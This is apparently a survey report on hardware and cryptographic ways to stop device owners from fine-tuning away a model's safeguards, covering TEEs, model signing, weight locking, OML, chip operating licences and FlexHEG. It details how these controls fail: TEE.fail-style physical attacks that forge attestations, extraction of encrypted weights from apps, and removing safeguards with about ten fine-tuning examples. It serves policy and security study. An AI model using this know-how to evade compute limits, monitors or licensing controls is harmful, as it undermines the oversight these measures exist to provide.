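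Running everything on a protected main processor, without the GPU, is far slower. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model entirely inside a processor's TEE, which took 211 seconds instead of the usual 6.8. Larger language models did not fit in the protected memory.

### Restricted fine-tuning on an owner's machine

Suppose consumer cards had a confidential mode, and the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model wanted owners to be able to adapt it to their own writing but not to remove its safeguards. The developer could publish only encrypted weights and keep the key on a server. The owner's text would never leave the house, which is an advantage over today's cloud fine-tuning services.

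| What happens | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| The owner downloads the encrypted weights and starts the developer's training program inside the TEE | No readable copy of the weights is already in circulation |
| The processor and the graphics card each sign a statement of what they are running, including a random number from the server | The statements cover everything that affects the program's behaviour, and nobody has extracted the signing keys |
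| The server checks both statements and sends the decryption key through a channel that ends inside the TEE | The server knows which hardware and firmware have flaws, and the two chips really are in the same machine |
| The program decrypts the weights and trains on the owner's text | The owner cannot read the protected memory, even with the case open |
| The program applies the developer's rules, for instance by screening the text or testing the finished model | The rules can recognise harmful fine-tuning, and the program has no serious bugs |
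| The program gives the owner answers, but saves the new weights only in encrypted form | The answers do not let the owner rebuild the model |

Gloria Z stresses that a launch hash can be correct but omit something important. The security firm Trail of Bits treated such gaps as a major source of vulnerabilities when it audited WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service. If the training program in this example read its rules from a settings file that the hash did not cover, the owner could edit the file and the attestation would still pass. The developer can fix this by including the file in the hash, but has to find every such gap before an owner does.

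The rules themselves are harder to get right. A cap on training time would achieve little, because Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten examples. The program would have to find those examples among perhaps thousands of harmless ones, or test the finished model well enough to detect the damage. OpenAI has the same problem with its paid fine-tuning service, but it can improve its filters at any time, whereas a program on the user's hardware would need an update to catch new tricks. The developer could force updates by requiring a new key each time the program starts, but the model would then stop working whenever the owner was offline.

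Even if every step worked, the scheme would restrict only one model. The owner could still download an open-weight model and fine-tune it outside the TEE. Gloria Z identifies the same gap in data centres, where an operator can run approved work in one virtual machine and something else in another. In her example, an operator with 10,000 GPUs diverts 1% of them, or 100, to secret work. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, those 100 would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP, a threshold in one proposed treaty. At home, the owner can divert the whole machine whenever the protected program isn't running.

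### DistilLock

Mohanty and colleagues have built DistilLock, a working version of part of this scheme. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The developer's teacher model runs on the user's own device, and the user trains a student from it on private data. The developer wants the teacher to work only with authorisation and its weights to stay secret.

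Since ordinary TEEs have no GPU and run language models about 50 times more slowly, DistilLock does most of the work on the unprotected GPU with scrambled weights. The developer shuffles the rows of the weight tables into a secret order, and only the TEE knows that order. Take an input of (2, 3) and weights of (10, 1). The correct result is 2 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 23. If the developer swaps the weights to (1, 10), the same input gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 32, which is wrong. The TEE swaps the input as well, to (3, 2), and the GPU gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 23 again. In matrix form, with x for the input, W for the weights and π for the shuffle:

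(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The shuffle and its reverse cancel out. DistilLock arranges the later layers to keep their results shuffled, so the TEE has to act only at the start. It also adds random numbers to the input before the GPU receives it and subtracts their effect afterwards, to stop the user from working out the order by comparing the input before and after shuffling.

The prototype ran less than 1.2% of its operations inside the TEE, compared with 3.6–16% for three earlier designs. These figures count operations rather than time, so they are only a rough guide to speed. Student models that learned from an authorised teacher improved on two standard tests, while those that learned from an unauthorised teacher got much worse because the teacher's outputs were effectively random.

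Mohanty and colleagues also tested whether the scrambled weights would help a thief. They trained copies of four small models on 8 tasks, starting from different amounts of stolen information. Copies that started from the readable weights were on average 1.69 times as accurate as copies that started from random numbers. Copies that started from DistilLock's scrambled weights were only 0.98 times as accurate as the random ones, so stealing those weights gave no advantage in this test. But the test covers only one kind of attack. Mohanty and colleagues argue that there are far too many possible orders for anyone to guess the secret one, but that doesn't rule out cleverer methods than guessing. ShadowNet, an earlier design that also disguised its weights, proved vulnerable to theft.

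DistilLock assumes that nobody can compromise the TEE. Its prototype relies on SGX, which Mohanty and colleagues describe as readily available on processors outside data centres, although Intel no longer builds it into new consumer chips. DistilLock also places no limits on the student, a small model whose weights the user can read and fine-tune however they like once training is finished. *CoreGuard* addresses a threat more relevant to training limits, which is that someone who cannot extract a protected model's weights might still be able to fine-tune it.

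### Checking a training run afterwards

AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, lets training run outside the TEE at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs, then uses the TEE to check samples of the work. Its purpose is to protect cloud customers, not to limit device owners. These customers pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to know that it used their data, trained for as long as it promised and didn't insert a hidden weakness.

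AFTune first has the company publish a hash of the starting model. It then divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes, so it can't change the record later. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE on the company's computers repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results with the record, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer never sees the weights.

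Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 2,048 examples took 62.8 seconds without AFTune. With AFTune and blocks of 4 layers and 16 steps, it took 74 seconds, or 18% longer, and the saved data filled 131 gigabytes. Checking one block took 76 seconds. Smaller blocks reduced the time for each check to 21 seconds, but training took 36% longer and the data filled 201 gigabytes.

The customer's chance of catching the company depends on how much the company cheats. If it tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, each check has about a 90% chance of missing, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the company tampers with only one block, the same 10 checks have a 1% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues argue that even a small risk deters a company, because customers who catch it cheating will never trust it again. They also suggest aiming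 checks at the places that a particular kind of cheating would have to affect. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how much work an audit takes when the auditor chooses samples by ranking parts of the run by the model's error and the size of its weight changes.

A regulator could in principle repurpose AFTune and ask device owners to prove what training they had done. Owners would have to save hundreds of gigabytes of records and submit the hashes during training. This might suit a company that had agreed to inspections. But AFTune can only check recorded runs, so it cannot show that the owner didn't do a second run with the recording switched off. A hobbyist would not risk losing customers by doing so.

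Mathematical proofs could replace the TEE, but they are much too slow for now. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes of extra computation to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced one token correctly.

### The attacks of autumn 2025

All the schemes above depend on the TEE keeping its secrets from whoever holds the machine. In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks showing that current server processors often fail to protect those secrets if the attacker can open the case.

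| Attack | What fell | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory | Physical access, about $50 |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with current DDR5 memory | Physical access, under $1,000 |

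Researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham reported Battering RAM, and The Hacker News is the source for its price. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel launched the affected DDR4 servers in 2021, so their protections had lasted about four years before the attacks. Its first processors with TDX launched in 2023, and their protections had lasted under three years.

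The most damaging attack was *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date. With that key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any computer, even one without a TEE. They also ran AI programs without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, which relied on accurate reports from the main processor. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts and basic tools, and describe the work as within reach of hobbyists.

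Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps to its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it never claimed to protect against them. AMD likewise announces no plans for mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it answered the report on Battering RAM in the same way. In December 2025, however, AMD released fixes for a different flaw in SEV-SNP that also required physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope too.

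When a TEE has an ordinary software flaw, the maker can issue an update, and servers can then use attestation to reject machines that haven't installed it. This does not work for TEE.fail, which exploits a weakness in the circuit that encrypts memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change this circuit with an update. The discontinued consumer version of SGX used stronger encryption that resisted such attacks, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel used weaker encryption on servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte. Fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes, far more than the consumer version could protect. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

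Two attacks from 2026 did not require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that an attack called Fabricked, which worked every time, gave a malicious server operator full access to memory that SEV-SNP was meant to protect and let them forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. Software attacks like these can become class breaks much more easily than attacks that require soldering.

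### Why a data centre is safer than a home

Intel and AMD can reasonably leave physical attacks out of scope because they expect their customers to lock up the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to get equipment in, attach it to a running server and get out, probably with help from several employees, any of whom might report it. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, according to the same essay, so most of the protection against physical attacks comes from the data centre's security rather than the chip.

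A training limit on home computers would need secure enclaves that resist physical attack, because the owner has free access to the hardware. Chip makers never promised this protection, but Schneier, a security expert, argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is no excuse for an enclave's failure, because it is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Policy documents sometimes assume that enclaves already have this protection. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, repeats a company's claim that they are "tamper-proof against physical access".

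The main responses to TEE.fail make the problem worse for home use. Because nobody can repair the chips, companies that rely on TEEs have started to check where the chips are, and some accept only processors that they know to be in a secure building. Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual essay, this should let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines as well as Google can, although the tools for it had not yet shipped. None of this helps a developer who wants to trust a home PC, because the operator vouching for it would be its owner, whom the limit is meant to restrain.

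A TEE in consumer cards might well prevent casual misuse by most owners for some years, provided that each owner has to defeat its limits separately. Defenders of the idea can argue that most people will never attack their own processor. Even $1,000 and a few evenings of delicate work would put off nearly everyone who just wants to try a forbidden fine-tune, especially if they might destroy an expensive computer.

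The reply is much weaker when the aim is to keep a model's weights secret. A single owner who extracted the decrypted weights could publish them, and everyone else could then fine-tune them on ordinary hardware without a TEE. The same is partly true of signing keys, because an owner can use a key from one machine to sign attestations for others until somebody notices and blocks it. A delay of a year or two could still help a company a lot if it will have replaced the model by then, but it is less useful to a developer who is worried about what people could do with the model, because the leaked copy will work just as well in ten years.

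## Signed weights and encrypted weights

A developer who can't rely on protected hardware in the owner's computer can still sign or encrypt the model file. Developers already do both, mainly to keep strangers from tampering with the file and competitors from copying it, but stopping an owner from fine-tuning the model is harder.

### How a developer signs a model

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which an industry body, the Open Source Security Foundation, published in June 2025. A language model usually comes as a folder that contains the weights, some settings and a tokenizer, the file that divides text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature covers the whole folder:

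1. The developer's signing program hashes every file.
2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the signature separately, so the model files themselves don't change.
4. Before loading the model, a user hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

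The developer can sign a model with its own key or through a signing service called Sigstore. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and it records the signing in a public log. If a rogue employee signed a model in the developer's name, the developer could spot the entry in the log.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends checking a model's signature when a model-sharing site receives the model, when a company chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to build another model. So the standard partly serves people who fine-tune, by assuring them that nobody has slipped a hidden weakness into their starting model.

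Signing models has spread faster than checking the signatures. Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tested automatic signing on its model-sharing site Kaggle, using the uploader's identity (OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025)). But Nvidia's users have to fetch the signature and run the check themselves, and a failed check only produces an error message, according to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) likewise finds that enforcement at download is still manual. The closest thing it found to an automatic check is a tool that Red Hat ships for companies' server clusters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) also notes that publishers on open model-sharing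 sites rarely sign the whole release, which leaves templates and settings open to tampering.

### What fine-tuning does to the signature

Suppose a developer publishes a signed model with three files, and an owner fine-tunes it on ten examples. The hashes here are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | e3a1 | 5c08 |
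| Settings | 70bd | 70bd |
| Tokenizer | 19f4 | 19f4 |

If training changed even one weight, from 0.1250 to 0.1251, the hash of the weights file would change. The manifest would still list the old hash, e3a1, so the check would fail. The owner can't fix this by editing the manifest, because the developer's signature would no longer match it. But the owner doesn't have to run the check, and the program that runs the model will load the new weights and answer questions as before. The owner can even sign the altered model with their own key and publish it. That signature would be valid, but it would identify the owner as the signer.

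If the owner trains an adapter instead, the original signature stays valid, because the adapter is a separate file and the original weights keep the hash e3a1.

A failed check is also weak evidence of what the owner has done. Many people who run models at home use quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Third parties usually make these copies, not the original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) audited the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies, on the sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 with usable files recorded enough about how its copies were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly and so confirm that they came from the signed original.

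This is partly a record-keeping problem. Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor when they supplied two missing details for four of the collections. Publishers could record those details in future, but today a device that accepted only files matching the original developer's signature would refuse most of what people download in this format.

### When a signature becomes a restriction

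A signature restricts the owner only if the device refuses unsigned weights and the owner can't replace the program that checks them. A home PC fails the second condition because its owner can install a different program. An iPhone comes closer because Apple approves the apps, but those apps load weights as ordinary data. To enforce signatures, Apple would have to require a check in every app that runs models, or make the operating system recognise weights in whatever format an app stores them.

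*AttestLLM* (2025) proposes a device that runs only the language models its maker has authorised. The maker hides a pattern, called a watermark, in the weights of each approved model, and a TEE checks for it in the outputs of the model's layers. The model runs outside the TEE, where a hypervisor ensures that it is the one the TEE checked. The purpose is commercial, to stop people from benefiting from the maker's hardware by running unauthorised models on it.

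AttestLLM would work less well as a training limit. A useful watermark has to survive small changes to the weights, so it might also survive fine-tuning. An altered copy of an approved model could then pass the check. The design also needs a device that won't start without the maker's hypervisor. Many phones can enforce that, but the owner of an ordinary PC can usually start a different system.

### Encrypted models in phone apps

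Encryption has a different weakness. A computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so an owner who can read the memory at that point doesn't need to break the encryption. The best evidence of how often this matters comes from phone apps, many of which contain small models, for instance to recognise faces or bank cards, that their makers want to keep from competitors.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores for *Mind Your Weight(s)*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) had no protection, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the model. They also report extracting readable models from 66% of the apps that did use protection. They kept their tools simple to show what a competent but not exceptional attacker could do on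 their own phone. A few companies had encrypted their models several times, or encrypted the app's code as well, but the researchers still extracted the models. App makers often license the same model, so extracting one could affect many apps, and 18 extracted models covered 347 apps.

Newer work gives little sign of improvement, but the evidence is limited. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a later tool, DeMistify, that extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73% of them to run. *THEMIS* (2025) and *TZ-LLM* (2025) still describe most models in apps as unprotected, but they rely on earlier surveys rather than a new count. *THEMIS* attributes the problem to developers who know little about model theft and lack ready-made tools to prevent it.

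Researchers have proposed many defences, but few are easy to adopt. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the defences dealt with intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attacks. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common title for survey papers), tried to reproduce published attacks and defences. Many had no public code or no longer worked, and some performed worse on real models than their inventors had reported. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in a survey of phone AI also titled *SoK*, conclude that existing defences are still partial and significantly reduce speed and ease of use.

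Some app makers may have decided that a small face-recognition model wasn't worth much effort to protect. The developer of a valuable language model would try harder. TZ-LLM, for example, runs a phone's language model inside Arm TrustZone. As long as TrustZone's memory protection holds, an owner who takes over the normal operating system still can't read the decrypted weights.

### Tying the weights to one device

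A developer can also encrypt weights so that only one device can unlock them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a licence of this kind for personal computers. The device registers with the developer's server by sending an attestation. The server checks it and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that device's security hardware can open it. If the owner copies the model and the licence to another computer, that computer can't recover the key.

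Vinjam and Narukulla have published a design for the licence and have patents pending on several parts of their wider system, but they have not published a working version or a test. The design also appears to leave the weights exposed in memory. They list TPMs and Apple's Secure Enclave among the hardware that could hold the key, but neither can run a large model, so once the key is released, the weights go into an ordinary program's memory. The design avoids saving them to disk, but Sun and colleagues found models in memory too. The licence would therefore stop casual copying between computers, but not an owner determined to get the weights out.

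*Tessera* (2026) addresses this gap by changing the chip. The manufacturer fuses a private key into each device, where only a secure enclave can use it. The developer encrypts each model with its own random key, then locks that key to the device and a hash of the approved app. The enclave passes the key directly to a decryption circuit beside the AI accelerator, and a hardware firewall keeps the main processor out of the memory that holds the readable weights. If the approved app blocks training, the owner can't simply load the same weights into another app. The scheme works only on new chips with these circuits, and it assumes that the owner can't extract the fused key or read the accelerator's memory by physical means.

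Another idea is to avoid storing a key. No two chips are exactly alike, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns the tiny differences into a fingerprint from which the device can regenerate its key when needed. This would be especially useful if it worked on hardware that people already own. However, in November 2026, *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* reviewed 37 such methods and concluded that no protection yet ties a model to one device, prevents copying and works on unmodified consumer hardware.

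The most extreme option is to build the weights permanently into the chip's circuits, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes. Neither the owner nor the developer could then change the weights, so every improved model would need a new chip.

### Networks that need a hardware key

Some designs leave the weights readable but make them useless without a secret in the hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes an earlier scheme called HPNN, in which the developer trains the network with a secret key. The weights give correct results only on a device that holds the same key. HPNN had already tied models to a key in trusted hardware when Vinjam and Narukulla described their use of TEEs for hardware-bound licences, which they believe is new.

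*LLA* (2025) adds the lock after training, which is much cheaper for a developer who already has a model. It shuffles some of the values passing through the network, and an accelerator with the right key restores their order. With a wrong key, the model's output should be much worse. LLA requires only small changes to an accelerator, but consumer graphics cards would still have to include them.

*CoreGuard* needs no new accelerator. Like DistilLock, it stores weights in an order kept secret inside the device's TEE, and it uses the TEE at only one point in the network. ShadowNet went back to the TEE for every layer. By CoreGuard's estimate, this would require 448 transfers for each token from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At about 3 megabytes each, the transfers would total 1.3 gigabytes and take about 1.3 seconds on a typical phone.

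CoreGuard's inventors are also among the few who tested their design against fine-tuning. They assumed that the attacker had the scrambled weights and plenty of training data for a new task. An attacker who fine-tuned the scrambled weights did only slightly better than one who could see only the model's answers. This result is close to what a training limit needs, but the inventors assumed that the TEE never fails, and they chose the attacks themselves.

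Outside researchers have broken similar designs. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that several prominent schemes for scrambling weights share a weakness and are variations on a few basic operations, including the shuffling that CoreGuard uses. With full control of the device but without breaking the TEE, they produced close copies of the protected models. The schemes they broke included ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published in 2025. They then proposed a stronger scheme that withstood their attack, but they don't claim that it would withstand a new attack aimed at it.

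The tests behind this result only covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attack also assumes that the developer started from a public model that the attacker can download, so a developer who had never published the base model might be safer. The result doesn't apply to graphics cards with confidential computing, where the weights don't need to be scrambled, but consumer cards don't offer that feature.

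PUF-based locks have also had problems. One small network for recognising handwritten digits was 96% accurate on the intended device and 53% accurate without the key, still far better than the 10% or so expected from guessing. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) then defeated the protection.

### OML: open distribution with control

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, set out what a developer would ideally want. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Anyone could download the model and run it at home, but each use would need the permission of the model's owner, who is normally its developer. (In OML, "owner" never means the person who owns the computer.)

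To ask a question x, the user's computer sends the developer h(x), a kind of fingerprint of the question. The developer combines this with a secret key k and returns a permission that works only for that question:

p = σ(h(x), k)

The model's answers should be almost as good as the original's with the right permission, and much worse with a wrong one. The developer could then refuse a harmful request, or charge for each answer, without running the model on its own servers.

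The permission p has to be so deeply entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues explain that putting a check in front of the model, so that it answers only if p is valid, fails because the user has the whole program and can find and delete the check.

They also prove that perfect protection is impossible against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted questions. Even with ordinary computing power, every permitted answer helps a user to train a copy. Under some simplifying assumptions, enough answers to make a good copy is

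N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error that the user will tolerate in the copy, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the tolerated error therefore requires four times as many answers. A developer who wants to prevent copying has to ration the permissions, which makes the model less useful to honest users.

Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to build OML. Obfuscation, which disguises the program's code, adds almost no delay but has not been proven secure against a skilled user. They rate TEEs as strong protection, but the attacks of autumn 2025 cast doubt on that rating when the user has physical access to the hardware. Fully homomorphic encryption, which calculates on data without decrypting it, has the best security but makes the work 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that takes ten seconds without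 it would take about three hours to twelve days.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects violations instead of preventing them. The developer trains the model to give secret responses to certain secret questions, called fingerprints. Companies that offer the model to the public sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to those companies' services. As with AFTune's spot checks, the chance of detection depends on how much a company cheats. With 50 questions, inspectors have a 99.5% chance of catching a company that hides 10% of its queries.

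In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the developer could add about 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. When the model contained 2,000 fingerprints or fewer, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning.

This could work well against companies, which have deposits to lose and public services to inspect. It wouldn't affect someone who runs the model privately at home, because an inspector can't query that person's computer. It also doesn't restrict training. OML 1.0 treats fine-tuning as normal and tries to keep the fingerprints intact through it.

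### Weights that are already public

None of these methods can recall weights that a developer has already published in readable form. The file has no expiry date and doesn't depend on a server. A 4-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The developer can delete the original download, but other people's copies will keep working. The developer can also withdraw its signature, but that would matter only to people who check it. Encrypting the next version doesn't protect the one already published.

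Converted copies make a recall harder still. The 198 collections that Liu and Tsai audited came from 61 publishers, and each can offer files whose hashes differ from the original's. A sharing site that blocked only the original hash would miss those files. A determined government could get the large sites to remove a model, which would make it harder for newcomers to find, but people who had already downloaded it could keep fine-tuning it.

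Some researchers therefore try to make the published weights themselves resist fine-tuning, by training a model so that later attempts to remove its safeguards fail or damage its other abilities. This would be the ideal training limit for home computers, since it would work offline and need no lock on the device. The results so far are discouraging. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that leading defences of this kind remain brittle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning may hold out for only minutes against an attacker who spends tens of dollars. It identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. Claims of success are also hard to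 compare, because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) has begun to address this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with these defences, against nine kinds of tampering.

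## Compute meters and operating licences built into chips

A limit built into the chip would apply to whatever the owner trains, including weights that anyone can download, whereas encrypting a model restricts only that model. Since 2024, researchers have proposed AI chips that count their own operations, or that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a signed permission called an operating licence. These proposals are designed for data centres, mostly to enforce export controls or treaties, but some of the ideas would also work on a graphics card.

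### Licences that run out

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a security module, a hardened circuit, on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. Where the rules require a licence, it would also check that the chip has a current one issued for that specific chip. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating, so the owner couldn't decline an update and keep using the chip. A regulator could also stop a licensed chip from working by refusing to renew its licence, for example if the buyer had broken an export agreement to get it.

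The licence has to expire because the owner can block a remote "off" command by keeping the chip offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore calls for a "deadman's switch", which leaves the chip off unless it has recently received permission.

RAND's version, also from 2024, is called offline licensing. The chip checks the licence's signature itself and needs no connection while it runs. According to Ansari, the GPU drops to 1% of its normal speed when the licence expires. Ansari also notes that Intel already sells a product, On Demand, that uses a similar method to unlock processor features.

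A licence can expire on a date or after a fixed amount of computation. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes licences of this kind for AI agents, points out that the amount must be set in a unit the hardware can measure, such as FLOP, tokens or running time. People still have to judge whether the computation did any harm.

Suppose a licence covers 10^20 FLOP and a good consumer card sustains 10^14 FLOP per second:

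10^20 ÷ 10^14 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A licence would last 11.6 days if the card ran at full speed without a break, or about three months at three hours a day. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 80 minutes and 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, so one licence would cover 208 such jobs.

RAND's 1% speed would also still allow fine-tuning. At 10^12 FLOP per second, the 80-minute job would take five and a half days, which is inconvenient but feasible. Removing a model's safeguards takes much less computation. If each of Qi and colleagues' ten examples had 500 tokens, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP, or four minutes on a card whose licence had expired. Ten passes would take 40 minutes.

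Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), proposed a version of offline licensing that needs no new circuits. This version requires signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip appears to have all three, and Petrie estimated that existing chips with these features could support licensing within a year. However, a sophisticated physical attack might need to defeat only one part of the chip.

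RAND also proposed limiting which chips can work together, an idea it calls Fixed Set. A chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips, and slowly with everything else. Ansari mentions one proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. The volunteers in Pluralis Research's 2026 training run needed connections of only 200 megabits per second, a fortieth of that, so the limit would not have affected them. It also would not affect someone fine-tuning on a single card, which doesn't need to communicate with other chips.

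### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single lock with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place. The blocks all work in the same way:

1. When the chip powers on, each block starts with an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
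3. The authoriser signs the number, and this signature serves as the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuit, then adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its task, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The random number stops owners from reusing a licence, as it does in remote attestation. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences a day for five years, the chance that a new 128-bit number would match any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25.

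A block of this kind needs only a public key and holds no secret, so an owner who examined the chip under a microscope would learn nothing that helped to forge a licence. To unlock the chip physically, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits. Defeating one block achieves very little, whereas an attacker usually needs to find only one weak point.

The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion:

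(40,000 × 10,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if those defences made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one wouldn't unlock the whole chip. In one kind, which uses no cryptography, the authoriser and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could know up to half the bits. To forge the next licence, they would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which could take up to 2^25 (about 34 million) attempts. If the block allows one attempt per second, trying them all would take about a year.

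The design is more exposed to failures that affect every chip at once. Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. That would be a class break, because owners would only need to install the forged licences. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. A mistake in the circuit would be even harder to repair, since an update cannot rewire a chip.

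### A second processor that watches the first

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that all data and instructions must pass through on the way in or out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can also burn out tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

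Besides switching the chip on or off, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to each result, stating how much computation went into it. The next guarantee processor adds its own chip's computation to the total. If three chips contribute 4 × 10^22, 3 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP to one model, the combined receipt shows 9 × 10^22. The developer could then send a regulator a signed statement that the model took less than 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, without revealing the exact figure. Receipts could also list hashes of the training data.

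These receipts could fill a gap in AFTune, which checks samples of a recorded training run but can't show that no other run took place. A guarantee processor accounts for everything its chip does, including idle time. If a month's receipts add up to all the work the chip could have done, it can't have done a secret run as well. A developer could still hide a run on chips that have no guarantee processor.

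FlexHEG can also enforce rules. A government could require a licence for large training runs, or make the guarantee processor block the chip unless its owner installed updated rules every three months or so. If the licence or the rules expired, the chip could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that always allowed certain uses. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights for owners and suggest it could permit any use of a group of chips too small to be dangerous, which would presumably include a single home computer.

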